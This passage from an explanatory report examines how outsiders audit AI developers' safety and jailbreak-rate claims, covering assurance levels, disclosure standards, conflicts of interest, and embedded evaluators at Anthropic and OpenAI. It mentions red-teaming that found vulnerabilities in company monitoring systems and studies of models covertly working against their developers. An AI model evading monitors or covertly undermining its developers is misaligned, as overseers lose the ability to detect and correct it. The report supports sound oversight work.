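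5. Rerun part of the test with new attacks. If the published rate is right, specialists who attack 20 of the scenarios afresh should break one or two. Breaking five or more would have only about a 2% chance. Either the original attacks were weak, the developer had trained the model to resist them, or the auditor's specialists are unusually good. Rerunning some of the old attacks as well would show whether the original result is reproducible.

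6. Compare the text with the evidence. This step catches accurate numbers with misleading descriptions, and bad results that the developer left out of its summary.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why the wording needs checking. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

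In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was literally consistent with that number, so checking the arithmetic alone would have found nothing wrong, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

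There can also be more logs than people can inspect. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Auditors who use AI to read logs should measure the AI's error rate, just as developers should measure the error rates of their graders.

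### From one figure to a whole company

All six steps could go well and the company could still be insecure. The audit of Heron covers email and wouldn't find a weakness in the browser, which the developer never tested. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which someone checks one part correctly and then draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

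- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier internal model or a version built for one customer goes unchecked.
- The developer changes a filter, tool or instruction after the audit.
- Each component is safe alone but dangerous in combination, for example when an agent links many harmless-looking steps.
- The public service is secure, but the servers that hold the model's weights aren't.

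They therefore recommend auditing the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with access to confidential information verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

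| Level | What the auditor needs | Time and rough cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model, control over some filters, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic safeguard failures | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
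| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models, decisions and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties |
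| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The audit of Heron would need roughly AAL-2 access, because at AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and recommend that the leading developers reach AAL-2 soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but even $1 million is a small sum for a leading developer.

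The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible in January 2026. The researchers thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. AAL-4 draws on arms control as much as on accounting. It could be used, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China, and it provides more certainty than a customer needs when choosing an email assistant.

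An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and should expire when those conditions change. If Heron's developer replaced filter version 14, for example, the audited 8% would no longer apply, and someone would have to test the new filter.

They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that, for a later study of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. That resembles AAL-2 access, but the study covered only a few questions about research speed, so it wasn't an AAL-2 audit of the company.

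Several of the 48 people credited on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably carry out such audits. This is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the paper recommends, but not about its account of what each level can miss, which is critical of today's audits.

### What the checker should disclose

Readers need to know who the auditor was, what access it had and who paid, because these affect how far they can trust the result. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluation reports cover six features:

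- the auditors' expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what would make the findings out of date
- how they carried out the evaluation and interpreted the scores
- their access to the system, and their time, computing power and funding
- the integrity of the process, meaning how the auditors were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. All of this could go in a section of an existing system card.

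Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on each feature.

| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What they evaluated | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity | 0.15 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero for integrity, including all seven from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute. None gave a comprehensive account of access. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work, and a report could earn full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed it. Most of the reports came from developers, so the averages don't describe outside checks alone. Even so, independent evaluators left out the facts that readers needed to judge their independence.

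Some evaluators now disclose much more. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the nonprofit's access, funding, staff selection and publication terms before work began. Transluce also promised to report any requests for further access that OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

### When the client pays

Companies pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, so an audit can still be useful when the client pays for it. But financial auditing depends on other protections. In the United States, independent directors rather than managers choose a listed company's auditor. Common accounting rules define profit, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors' work. The law also restricts what else auditors can sell to the same client.

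Many of these rules followed the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Companies had already been paying their own auditors for decades, and Congress kept that arrangement but added controls on the relationship.

AI developers choose their evaluators and negotiate a separate contract with each, and there is no common definition of a successful attack. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, an evaluator that loses one client may lose much of its income. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, standard contract terms, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

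An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still depends on it for access, which the developer can withdraw. METR relies on donations and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but AI companies still give it free use of their models. METR still published an awkward finding about Anthropic in November, the month the company planned to sell shares to the public. This case is encouraging, but readers can't tell whether an evaluator has softened other findings or chosen not to pursue them.

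Secrecy also makes outside assessments harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Investors don't see a financial auditor's working papers either, but the oversight board can inspect them. METR's readers have no comparable body to rely on.

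Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, has closer commercial ties to the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The comparison with accounting supports the letter, because US rules generally forbid financial auditors to have close business relationships with their clients.

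Gray Swan has a different conflict of interest. It supplies attack tools and benchmarks to developers and also ranks their models in its public tracker. Gray Swan says it funds the tracker itself, so developers don't pay for their places in the ranking. But it could still lose business if a low ranking embarrasses a customer. Developers that received attacks from the competition it runs to use in training may also score better, even if nobody intends to favour them.

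The tracker's figures don't show such a bias, and Gray Swan's experience with developers probably improves its tests. Gray Swan could reduce the doubt by marking its customers in the ranking and stating which developers had received similar attacks before the test. Better still, another organisation could rerun a sample of the results.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". In principle, embedded evaluators could inspect records that a visiting tester would not know to request.

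Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

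These terms don't apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A reader who sees that "independent evaluators" reviewed a report should check which tier they were in.

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms in the table come from that announcement, Transluce's post, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

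| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second study of monitoring is not yet final |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no public results on internal-only models |
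| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. The public can't see Transluce's full findings, but they go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside management.

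The limits on talking to staff are a more serious weakness. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

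Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps casual or mistaken remarks from becoming public findings, but it also lets OpenAI withhold accurate information that only staff can provide. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

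Employees may be reluctant to talk to auditors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage employees from speaking frankly in the interviews that an audit needs.

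Developers have reason to limit access, since every outsider who holds confidential material gives thieves another target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on site with company hardware, which doesn't narrow what they can read. Security alone therefore doesn't justify keeping them away from test records or staff.

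OpenAI's four pilots concern misbehaviour by the models themselves and the company's ability to detect it, an understandable focus after the summer's incidents. None is designed to check how often outsiders can jailbreak or hijack its released products, so the presence of embedded assessors doesn't confirm the security figures in a system card. Accenture's planned work for Anthropic includes adversarial testing, which could come closer to checking such figures.

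### Pledges, laws and completed work

Amodei's and Altman's promises are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of several AI companies signed on September 29. The companies agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its pilots support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such pilots are enough, a developer can satisfy the accord with a six-week study of a subject it helped to choose.

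Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and given some legal protection to developers that obtained a certificate. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. Neither California bill, as introduced, would have required developers to commission an audit.

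If the Illinois requirement lets auditors rely on the company's own statements, a developer could pass every year with an AAL-1 review that would miss cherry-picked results. Legislators could prevent this without naming a benchmark by giving auditors a right to see the full list of tests, the logs and a sample of graded attacks.

By early December 2026, most of the completed work was voluntary. METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. According to METR, its staff had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and another three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

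The embedded programmes had produced less. METR had started work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's November study of research speed was separate from that programme. Transluce was due to begin at OpenAI that month. No embedded team appears to have published a full assessment, nor does anyone yet appear to have audited a system card's jailbreak or prompt injection rate from the test logs to the published sentence.
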